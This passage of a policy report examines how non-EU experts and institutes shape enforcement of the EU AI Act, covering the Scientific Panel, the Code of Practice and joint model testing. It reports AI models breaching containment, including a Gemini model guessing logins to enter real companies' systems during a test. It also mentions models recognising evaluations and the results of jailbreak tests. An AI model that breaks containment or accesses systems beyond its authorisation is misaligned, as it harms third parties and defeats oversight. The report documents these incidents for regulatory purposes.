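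Other employers have announced their own members. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, listed the workplaces of ten members. The University of Essex's *Essex professor chosen for AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026) covered the Greek member, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), an American research organisation, covered one of the two Lithuanian members. The table shows the members from these announcements who are EU nationals working outside the EU or non-EU nationals working inside it.

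| Member | Nationality | Workplace | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Irish | University of Cambridge | EU |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Spanish | University of Cambridge | EU |
| Lorenzo Pacchiardi | Italian | University of Cambridge | EU |
| Alessandro Abate | Italian | University of Oxford | EU |
| Haralambos Mouratidis | Greek | University of Essex | EU |
| Mantas Mazeika | Lithuanian | Center for AI Safety, United States | EU |
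| Sahar Abdelnabi | Egyptian | Research institutes in Tübingen, Germany | Outsider |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Ukrainian | Research institutes in Tübingen, Germany | Outsider |
| Zhijing Jin | Chinese | University of Toronto and a Max Planck institute in Germany | Outsider |

At least five EU nationals on the panel work at British universities, while two members are British nationals. The panel would probably have broken the four-fifths rule if the Commission had applied it to workplace instead of nationality. Six of the EU nationals in the table would count as outsiders, and only two members, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, would clearly move the other way. That would make 15 outsiders if the remaining members work where their nationality suggests. The true number may be higher, because the table covers only members whose employers announced the appointment. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, one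 of the panel's three Germans, is a founder of Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception.

The rule guarantees that every member state has a citizen on the panel, which is what the states wanted. It also limits how many members can come from any one country, so American researchers can't fill the panel even though many of the world's specialists are American. But it doesn't control where members gained their expertise, who pays them or which government could put pressure on their employer. A Lithuanian at an American research organisation is as exposed to decisions in Washington as an American colleague there. The rule also treats two researchers who work entirely in Germany as outsiders.

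British universities' knowledge reaches the AI Office through EU citizens who work at those universities. This is useful for Britain but unreliable. The British government has no say in who these people are or what they advise, and much of the contact would disappear if British universities recruited fewer EU researchers or if the Commission gave more weight to where experts work.

### The panel and the loss-of-control incidents

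The panel's first urgent matter arose within months. After the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures in July, Google reported a similar case in September. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

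On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the panel to discuss these incidents. The agenda also covered "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen took part.

Members then helped the AI Office write its formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, say whether any had affected the EU, and describe what they had since changed in their safety practices. The Commission has not published which members proposed which questions, so particular questions can't be credited to British or Canadian experts. But the panel's expertise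 did go into a legal demand that the companies have to answer. AISI relies on voluntary agreements and can't make such demands.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubt about whether the Act covers these incidents at all, and the panel can't settle that question. The Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that it ran a laboratory test that went wrong, and the AI Office could reply that it stopped being a laboratory test when the model reached another company's servers. Panel members can explain what a model did and whether the developer could have prevented it, but the Commission and, if a company appeals, the EU's courts will interpret the law.

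At its meeting on 23 November, the panel began planning longer-term work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. AISI and American evaluators have studied all of these intensively except manipulation. Over the next two years, the panel's advice could decide which test methods the AI Office treats as sound, and foreign members may have more influence through that advice than through any single alert.

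### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum, a larger body, advises the Commission on the whole Act, including standards. MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported that it has 174 members from industry, civil society and academia. Its members may represent particular interests, while members of the Scientific Panel must be independent of providers. EU agencies and the European standards bodies have permanent places.

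Foreign organisations can take part in the forum through European offices, much as American companies do in JTC 21. In November 2026 the forum elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial members (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The non-commercial co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, is deputy director of the European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group based in Washington. According to the European Commission, the AI Office may also invite other interested groups to join as observers. A forum with so many members will struggle to give detailed technical advice, so a foreign testing laboratory would gain more from having one member on the Scientific Panel than from observer status in the forum.

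### Who wrote the Code of Practice

Foreign experts probably had their greatest influence on the EU's AI rules before either body existed, when they helped write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A provider that doesn't follow the Code has to show the AI Office that its own method is adequate. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code, so it now shapes how they document their models and manage risk.

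The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code and in September 2024 named 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and other participants commented on the drafts. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judged the Code adequate.

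Three of the 13 were nationals of countries outside the EU and EEA:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk.
- Nitarshan Rajkumar, also Canadian, was a vice-chair of the same group. He had earlier advised the British government and helped to set up what became AISI.
- Rishi Bommasani, an American researcher at Stanford University, was a vice-chair for the rules on transparency.

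Several of the EU nationals worked outside the EU too. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who chaired the group on companies' internal governance, had a post at Stanford. One of her vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, who is Swedish, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute.

Drafting gave these people real power over the text because participants did not vote on it. The chairs read the comments, decided which to accept and wrote the next version. Zenner credited much of the Code's adoption to the vice-chairs, who had practical expertise and put in "countless hours". They still had to write something that the Commission would approve and companies would sign, which limited what they could demand.

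The companies also had influence. Developers of general-purpose models attended separate workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave them privileged access. The AI Office had a practical reason for the workshops, since a voluntary code that no developer signed would have been of little use. Signatories continue to meet in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code, and the taskforce had held four meetings by late 2026. Many of the most important signatories are American companies, so they can still influence how the AI Office interprets the Code.

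Four of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs now sit on the Scientific Panel: Bengio, Anderljung, Matthias Samwald of Austria and Céline Castets-Renard of France. They can therefore advise the AI Office on the Code they helped to write. This gives the Office continuity, but it also gives these members a stake in defending the Code's approach.

### What the Code took from abroad

The Act required the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it organised the Code, and some of the Code's provisions closely match earlier work from outside the EU. The clearest example is that providers of the most capable models must write a "Safety and Security Framework", which explains how they will identify serious risks, when a risk becomes unacceptable, and what they will do before a model reaches that point.

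Companies had been writing documents like this since 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to specific signs that a model had become more dangerous. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 AI companies made a non-binding promise to publish similar frameworks and define the risks they would consider intolerable. Fourteen months later, the Code made frameworks with the same basic design a way to comply with EU law. The AI Office can now ask a signatory for its framework and check whether the company follows it.

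A rule on who is responsible for risk inside a company has a longer history. Commitment 8 of the Code requires providers to assign four kinds of responsibility. "Risk ownership" belongs to the managers whose teams build and release the model. "Support and monitoring" belongs to specialists who help and check on those managers, such as a chief risk officer's department. "Assurance" belongs to people, such as internal auditors, who independently test whether the system works. "Oversight" belongs to the board or one of its committees. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these responsibilities in detail.

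This is very close to the "three lines" model that banks and other large companies have used for years. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a US-based professional body, did much to spread it. Managers are the first line, risk specialists the second and auditors the third, with a board above them. In its report, the Commission accepts that the Code's measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries.

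The three-lines model also has a likely path into the Code through Britain. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in a 2022 paper that AI developers should adopt it. His colleague Anderljung was later a vice-chair of the group that wrote the governance rules. Schuett's paper may not have been the source, because European banks and regulators also knew the model. But the connection shows how an idea can pass from American auditing to a British institute and then into an EU document without government involvement.

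Others had tried out both provisions before the EU adopted them. That may be the easiest way for outside expertise to reach EU rules, because the drafters could see that companies were able to comply. But when regulators adopt a practice that companies designed for themselves, they can also adopt its weaknesses, such as thresholds vague enough for a company to decide that it has not crossed them.

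### Jobs at the Commission

Advisers can recommend an investigation, but the AI Office's own staff run it, and nationality matters far more for staff than for advisers. The EU's Staff Regulations require officials to be citizens of a member state, and similar conditions apply to the temporary and contract staff who fill many specialist posts. Norwegians are in the same position as Canadians, even though Norway applies most single-market law.

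The same regulations let the appointing authority grant exceptions to this rule. In principle, the Commission could hire a British specialist in biological risk if it couldn't find an equally good EU citizen. But exceptions need a justification and take time, and the AI Office already loses candidates to hiring delays, so a department that needs someone quickly has good reason to look for EU citizens first.

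Britain's departure from the EU meant that British staff at the Commission would lose their EU citizenship unless they held another EU nationality. The regulations allowed the Commission to dismiss officials who no longer met the nationality condition. In March 2018 its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said that it would not dismiss officials simply because they were British, except where there was a conflict of interest or an international obligation. Many stayed, and some took Belgian, Irish or another EU nationality. New British candidates lost access to the ordinary recruitment competitions, so as the remaining British officials retire, the Commission will have fewer people who know the British system first-hand.

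The nationality rule affects staff much as it affects the Scientific Panel. An EU citizen who has spent a career in London is already eligible. A Briton with an Irish grandparent may be able to claim an Irish passport and apply, but an equally qualified colleague with no claim to EU citizenship can't.

### Lending an official to Brussels

Governments can lend experts to the Commission through secondment. A seconded national expert's own employer keeps paying their salary while they work there, and the Commission normally adds allowances for living away from home.

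Under the Commission's 2008 decision, these secondments initially last six months to two years. Extensions can bring the total to four years, or six in exceptional cases. Candidates normally come from a public administration, have at least three years of relevant experience and have worked for their employer for at least a year.

Nationality also restricts eligibility here, but less than it does for permanent staff. The ordinary route is open to nationals of EU and EFTA countries, so Norwegian and Swiss officials are eligible. Others need special permission from the Commission's personnel department. The standard vacancy notice has a space where the Commission can name other countries whose officials may apply, so it could open a particular AI Office post to British or Canadian officials without changing the rules.

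The host department gains a specialist at low cost, and the lending government gets back an official who knows how the Commission works. The expert must act only in the Commission's interests and may not take instructions from the government that pays them. They assist permanent officials and can't commit the Commission to anything on their own. For example, a tester on loan from AISI could help design an evaluation of a new model, but an EU official would have to decide what to do with the results.

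No government outside the EU appears to have announced a loan of staff to the AI Office. The known moves between the AI Office and AISI were job changes. A new employee brings their knowledge, but their old institute keeps no link to the work and has no right to have them back. Direct exchanges between safety institutes avoid some of the staff rules but don't place anyone inside the office that enforces the Act.

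The most useful secondments would be the hardest to arrange. An AISI tester who knows how to get past a model's safeguards may have learned this under a confidentiality agreement with the developer, and couldn't simply pass it on to a regulator that can fine the same company. Developers might also share less with AISI if they expected its staff to be seconded to the regulator soon afterwards. The two sides could start with general skills, such as designing tests and judging whether a company has run one properly, and keep experts off cases involving developers they have recently tested.

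### Evaluators under contract

The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. Like panel members, these experts must have expertise, be independent of providers, and be able to work carefully and objectively. Nationality isn't one of these conditions, and the panel's four-fifths rule applies to its membership as a whole, so the Commission could choose a British expert for a particular evaluation.

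When the Commission picks a panel member to evaluate an AI model, it has to check whether the evaluation would compromise any task they are already doing for the panel. If so, it gives that task to someone else. Without the check, a member could test a model for the AI Office and then advise the panel on how seriously to take the results.

The AI Office uses public tenders for larger jobs. In 2025 it invited bids for six technical assistance contracts worth about €9 million in total. Five covered specific risks, including cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The sixth was for software to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The sum is small next to AISI's annual budget, but the AI Office can use it to pay for specialists it can't hire.

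EU tenders are open to companies established in the EU and, where a trade agreement covers the service, to companies from other countries. Britain, Canada, Switzerland and the United States have joined the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which covers only some services. A foreign evaluator that can't bid directly may be able to work as a subcontractor or set up a European subsidiary. For a small research organisation, the paperwork may be a bigger obstacle than its founders' nationality.

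The Code creates a separate market for evaluators, in which developers pay. Under the Code, signatories with the most capable models should have qualified outside evaluators test them, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator. The evaluators don't have to be European. Organisations such as Apollo Research in London and METR in California already do this work, so their methods can reach the AI Office through the reports that developers submit.

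Evaluators hired by the companies they examine depend on those companies for income and access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh finding risks losing the next contract. The Commission's contracts avoid that problem, because the AI Office pays and can require the provider to cooperate.

### How strict should the limits be?

Limits on foreign participation have a democratic justification. EU citizens can vote out the governments and members of the European Parliament that passed the AI Act, and they can reasonably expect people who answer to EU institutions to enforce it. Officials who open investigations or propose fines use public power, and almost every government reserves some such jobs for its own citizens, so the AI Office's preference for EU citizens is not unusual.

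The argument is weaker for advisers. The Scientific Panel can't fine anyone, and the AI Office can close the panel's alerts. A foreign expert on the panel can influence decisions only by persuading their colleagues, most of whom are EU nationals, and then the officials who decide. The quota may still help the panel's standing with member states, which might trust its warnings less if most of its members were American. But a panel without the right specialists would lose credibility too, and Zenner worried that a quota could fill seats with generalists. The membership list includes well-known specialists in testing advanced models, many of them EU citizens working abroad, but the panel has published too little to show how much the other members contribute, so it's unclear whether he was right.

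Confidentiality is a more practical concern. Panel members and evaluators may see trade secrets or details of how a model's safeguards fail, which would be valuable to a rival company, a foreign government or a criminal. The regulation restricts documents to a few people and requires members to sign a declaration of confidentiality. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks it, but dismissal may not deter someone who lives outside the EU and no longer wants the position. Citizenship gives only limited extra protection, since an EU citizen living in California is also beyond the reach of most national authorities in Europe.

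Governments can also pressure the organisations that employ experts. The White House, which briefly had developers withhold models from AISI, could make similar requests of American research organisations whose staff advise the EU. This is the best reason for the Commission to consider experts' employers as well as their nationality. Under the existing rules, it could keep the quota as it is and ask, before assigning each sensitive task, whether the expert's employer is free to let them do it.

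Conflicts of interest force the hardest trade-off, between expertise and independence, because the people who know most about advanced models have usually worked with the companies that make them. Miles Brundage, one of the panel's two Americans, worked at OpenAI until 2024. The call for experts required applicants to declare jobs, consultancies, research funding and advisory posts from the previous five years, and shareholdings above a set value. A declared interest did not automatically disqualify an applicant. The Commission could reject them, or appoint them but exclude them from certain discussions and votes.

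The rule on contracts is less clear when the contract belongs to a member's employer. An evaluator may have no personal agreement with a developer but work for an organisation that is paid to test that developer's models. The regulation's ban covers the expert's own employment and contracts, though the declaration form should reveal the employer's work. Banning all such evaluators would exclude some of the panel's most experienced testers, many of whom work in Britain and the United States. Zenner thought these ties were acceptable if enough members had none and the group as a whole was impartial. That would work better for general advice than for a decision about a single company, where one well-informed member with a financial tie could sway the rest.

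## What passes between national AI safety institutes, and does it reach EU rules?

National AI safety institutes mostly exchange methods, such as translated test questions, software, settings and lessons about what makes a result unreliable. The AI Office takes part, so some of this knowledge reaches the people who enforce the AI Act. But the institutes' joint tests have mostly used models that anyone can download, and no participant has to accept another's results.

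### Ten members and a new name

The United Kingdom set up its AI safety institute in November 2023. A year later, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU, and France is also a separate member. Eight of the ten members are from outside the EU, whereas outsiders are not a majority in JTC 21 or on the Scientific Panel. Norway and Switzerland are not members of the network.

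The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names. The network now focuses on how to measure what AI can do, and leaves each government to decide how to respond to the results.

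### The pilot: one model, three sets of scores

In the first joint test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model made by Meta, on public sets of questions. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model had probably already mastered two of these sets, but the institutes wanted to learn about the process.

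On school mathematics problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. The teams exchanged code and read each other's transcripts. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

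On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the differences came from defensible choices. The score combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Four worked examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| Britain | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |
| United States | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

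If a law had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed the American test and failed the other two. The institutes responded by reporting a range of scores under different instructions instead of a single score. A regulator who receives a single score from a developer has reason to ask how the developer got it.

The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, and the members concluded that they needed native speakers to test languages fairly.

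### Ten languages

The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, drew on those speakers. Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different set-up changed the results.

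A third model graded each response as acceptable or not, and people at the institutes then checked its grades in the languages they knew. According to the human grades, one model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and jailbreaking was the most common weakness. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

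The automated grader was less reliable than the institutes wanted. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. It often accepted a harmful response because the response began with a warning. In one case, a user asked about DNA testing a lock of hair they had from a named man at a stated address. The model explained the practical requirements and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader passed the response, but the human reviewer thought it helped with an invasion of privacy.

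Canada's reviewers, who handled Cantonese and Farsi, found that the correct answer to a prompt can depend on a country's law. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there.

The AI Office can reuse the method but not most of the results. The exercise covered only two of the EU's 24 official languages, English and French. Someone would have to repeat the work to find out whether a model's safeguards work in Polish or Greek.

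The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which Britain led. It tested Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts from a benchmark that France had developed for its own use. Britain ran each task and prompt ten times. The members had agreed on their instructions to the model in advance and all used Inspect, AISI's testing software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that these steps saved much of the time that had gone into reconciling results in the pilot. The European Commission contributed to the analysis.

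### Testing agents

The network published its third and largest exercise in Vancouver in July 2025. It covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks, which the institutes translated from English into eight languages. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, while others looked innocent but contained a trap, such as a request to post a file of tweets, one of which included a password. The tools were simulated, so a failed test could not hurt anyone.

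Agents behaved less safely than chatbots had. They passed about 40% of the tasks in English. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one. The two automated graders disagreed with people on 23% and 28% of cases, usually because the graders were too lenient.

The AI Office had its largest role in the cybersecurity part. It ran the tests alongside Britain, which led the work, and Australia. All three gave two open models the same "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They started with identical settings, including ten attempts at each task, and then each changed different settings to see which ones affected the results.

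The choice of puzzles affected the results most. In one set of runs, the stronger model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on the Intercode benchmark and 11% on Cybench. Changing the instructions or removing one of the tools had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text the models could produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), barely helped. One model tended to give up early, while the other kept restating a plan that had already failed. The models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

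These findings are useful to an office that reviews tests run by others. A developer may report that its model can't carry out a cyberattack when the model failed only because it ran out of tokens or couldn't open a file. Officials who have run such tests know to ask for the transcripts.

### Who did the work

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports on the three exercises to count how often each member led an exercise or part of one, how often it ran models, and how often it led or designed something new, such as a set of tasks.

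| Member | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Singapore and Britain did most of the work that determines what a test measures. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and provided the grading guides. The AI Office ran tests that others had designed. The published record suggests that in 2025 the office was still learning from the others at least as much as it was teaching them, although the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes its contribution as "deep technical expertise".

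These counts may be incomplete, because the pilot's report names only its three leaders and a report may omit work that a member did. They also don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose not to run models or lacked the means. Still, the AI Office's role grew from commenting in the second exercise to running tests in the third, where it had four named contributors.

The United States took no part in the third exercise, although the testers used a version of Cybench that its institute had built. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network up to October 2026, but smaller groups have worked together. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes how the Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office and customer-service work.

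### What the members agree on

The network has since tried to turn these lessons into guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they design it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and set it up accordingly;
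- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and how well they apply outside the test;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members did not agree on whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. They also left open which tests to do first when money and staff are short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

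The first full guidance document followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. It covers automated evaluations, in which software scores the responses, and is meant for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI for governments and companies. NAAIMES (2026), cited by the network's abbreviated name, builds on an earlier American text, NIST AI 800-2. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance's advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, keeping logs and fixing common faults. The guidance also covers "elicitation", the work of getting a model to show what it can do. The pilot had shown that elicitation could move a score by almost ten points.

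Several members published their own views on the open questions. France's institute recommended working out which decision a test will inform, and running quick tests before expensive ones. Canada's institute favoured openness, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. The AI Office's Safety Unit wrote a post for the same series, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED). EU officials therefore help write the network's advice as well as receive it.

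### From the network to the AI Office

This advice could have a legal use under the Act. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not define the state of the art. Guidance that testers from ten governments have agreed on is good evidence of it, and a developer could cite that guidance to show that its tests were adequate. The AI Office would find it awkward to reject a method it had helped to recommend.

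The network's methods could also reach the AI Office through the outside evaluators that developers hire under the Code of Practice. The network wrote its guidance for organisations like these, and if they adopt it, its methods will appear in developers' reports to the office, even if the office never cites the network. Methods can also spread through software: the cybersecurity testers worked in Inspect, so AI Office staff have used a British tool that sets how a test records a model's messages and actions.

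The guidance has no legal force. It isn't a harmonised standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity, and it doesn't oblige the AI Office to accept a test by AISI or any other member. The main documented link to enforcement is that AI Office staff have run the network's tests and written for its series. This is good evidence that they learned from the network, but it doesn't prove that a particular requirement, evaluation method or tender came from it. The office could have learned the same lessons from academics, developers or staff who had worked at AISI.

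### The International AI Safety Report

The institutes also draw on the International AI Safety Report, a shared assessment of the scientific evidence that governments commissioned at Britain's AI summit in 2023. UK AISI published the first version in May 2024 as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and around 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, have nominated people to its advisory panel. The report doesn't recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it.

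The report's main link to EU rules is Bengio. He was leading the Code of Practice's group on technical safety measures when the January 2025 edition came out, and he now sits on the Scientific Panel. That edition covered the four risks the Code singles out: chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The overlap doesn't prove that the Code took its list from the report, because several companies' safety frameworks already covered some of the same risks. But the Code's drafters could point to evidence assembled with help from both EU and non-EU governments.

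The second edition warned that testing had become harder, partly because models more often recognise when they are being tested. That matters to the AI Office, which must rely on tests to judge whether a provider has reduced a risk. The third joint exercise had raised a related concern and recommended realistic tasks and tools.

### Britain's agreements with Canada and Norway

Some cooperation is bilateral. Britain and Canada began a partnership on AI safety science in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of advanced models and how to test them. The two governments will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so neither is certain to happen. Canada's institute, which ran no models in the network's published exercises, would probably gain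 most from joint testing with AISI.

Under the partnership, the two countries also plan to work on compatible AI security standards so that each can recognise the other's good practice. If they took a shared position in the international committee whose work JTC 21 can adopt, that position could reach the EU as part of an international standard.

Britain and Norway signed a broader statement on 12 November 2026, which also covers computing, defence and research. AISI and AI Norway, the Norwegian government's AI centre, are to share good practice on security and testing and exchange knowledge about advanced models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

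The EU consults Norway on single-market rules, so Norwegian officials could draw on methods they learn from AISI when they comment on EU proposals, though Britain can't require them to.

AISI and the AI Office have worked together directly in the network, mainly on the 2025 cybersecurity tests. Those tests used open models and published puzzles, so the two could share almost everything. Cooperation on an unreleased model would be harder, because they would have to agree on what the developer had allowed AISI to disclose and whether the AI Office could use that information in an investigation.

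### The call for mandatory testing

In September 2026, a group of governments asked for more than cooperation among testers. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls on companies to adopt safety procedures that include mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on United Nations members to consider an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds.

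On 21 September the list of signatories had leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen:

- eight EU states: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain;
- two EEA states outside the EU: Iceland and Norway;
- ten others: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

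The list remained open, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries on it the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. At least four of the network's ten members were missing, including the two countries with the most experience of testing models before release. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, so its absence from the list did not mean it opposed international rules.

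The call is not binding. Only part of it goes beyond existing EU law, because the Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Its main value to the Commission is political, because Canada, Australia and Singapore have no equivalent law on advanced models and their leaders have now endorsed some of the ideas that the Commission is enforcing. If those countries turned the call into law, their institutes would need the same kinds of evidence from developers as the AI Office does, and would have more reason to share the work of checking it.

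### Access, secrecy and enforcement

AISI's most valuable knowledge comes from unreleased models, which developers provide voluntarily. In autumn 2026, the White House had developers withhold new models for 17 days, which showed that one member of the network can interrupt what another learns. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give AISI a right to access. In the meantime, they want it to rely less on early access and do more work that doesn't depend on it, such as developing Inspect and researching ways to verify what AI systems do. The EU would lose little from this shift in the short run, because it mostly receives methods and software through the network. Over time, testers would have less to teach if they no longer saw the newest models.

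Secrecy also limits the exchange. A working method for extracting a weapons recipe from a model is important evidence for a regulator but dangerous to circulate. The renewed partnership between Britain and Canada provides for sharing sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Four of them belong to the network and none belongs to the EU, so some network members may not see the most serious findings. European governments have intelligence ties with Britain too, but a warning that reaches a national agency in Paris or Berlin doesn't automatically reach the AI Office.

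Developers may also object if what AISI finds in their models goes to the AI Office, which can fine them. The joint exercises mostly avoided this problem by concentrating on methods. The pilot did publish scores for a named model, Llama 3.1 405B, but on general benchmarks such as school mathematics. The two later exercises did not identify which model got which score. The summary of the second exercise names Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but the full report gives their results only as Model A and Model B. Testers could still learn from the results, but no one could use them as evidence against Mistral or Google.

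Information that the AI Office obtains by legal order is also hard to pass on. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential material, but allows the Commission to exchange it with regulators in third countries that have agreed to keep it confidential. AISI may not qualify, because it is a testing body with no regulatory powers. If the AI Office learned from OpenAI's answers how a model had escaped a test environment, it could share general lessons with the network, but AISI might have to ask OpenAI for the details itself.

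## Would the EU accept AI tests and certificates issued outside it?

The EU does not yet accept AI Act certificates from bodies outside its single market, because none of its agreements with other countries mentions the Act. The makers of most high-risk AI systems, inside or outside the EU, check the systems themselves, so foreign certificates would mainly help companies that sell biometric systems, or products such as medical devices that already need an outside check.

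### What mutual recognition covers

A company that sells one product in two markets may have to pay two laboratories to test it. Governments can remove the second test with a mutual recognition agreement. According to *Mutual recognition agreements*, a summary on the EU's law website EUR-Lex, the two sides choose which types of product the agreement covers, and each designates laboratories and certifiers on its own territory. The agreement lists the approved bodies and sets up a joint committee to settle problems.

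The approved bodies apply the importing side's rules. If a Japanese company makes radio equipment that needs an independent check before sale in Europe, an approved Japanese laboratory can test it against EU law, and the EU accepts the result whether or not the equipment also meets Japanese law.

Recognising another country's rules is a bigger step than recognising its tests, because each side then accepts products made to the other's requirements. The House of Commons Library (2018), the British parliament's research service, called the recognition of tests "a much more limited concept". An agreement with Britain on AI certificates would only let a British laboratory certify that a system met the EU's requirements, without committing the EU to approving Britain's approach to AI.

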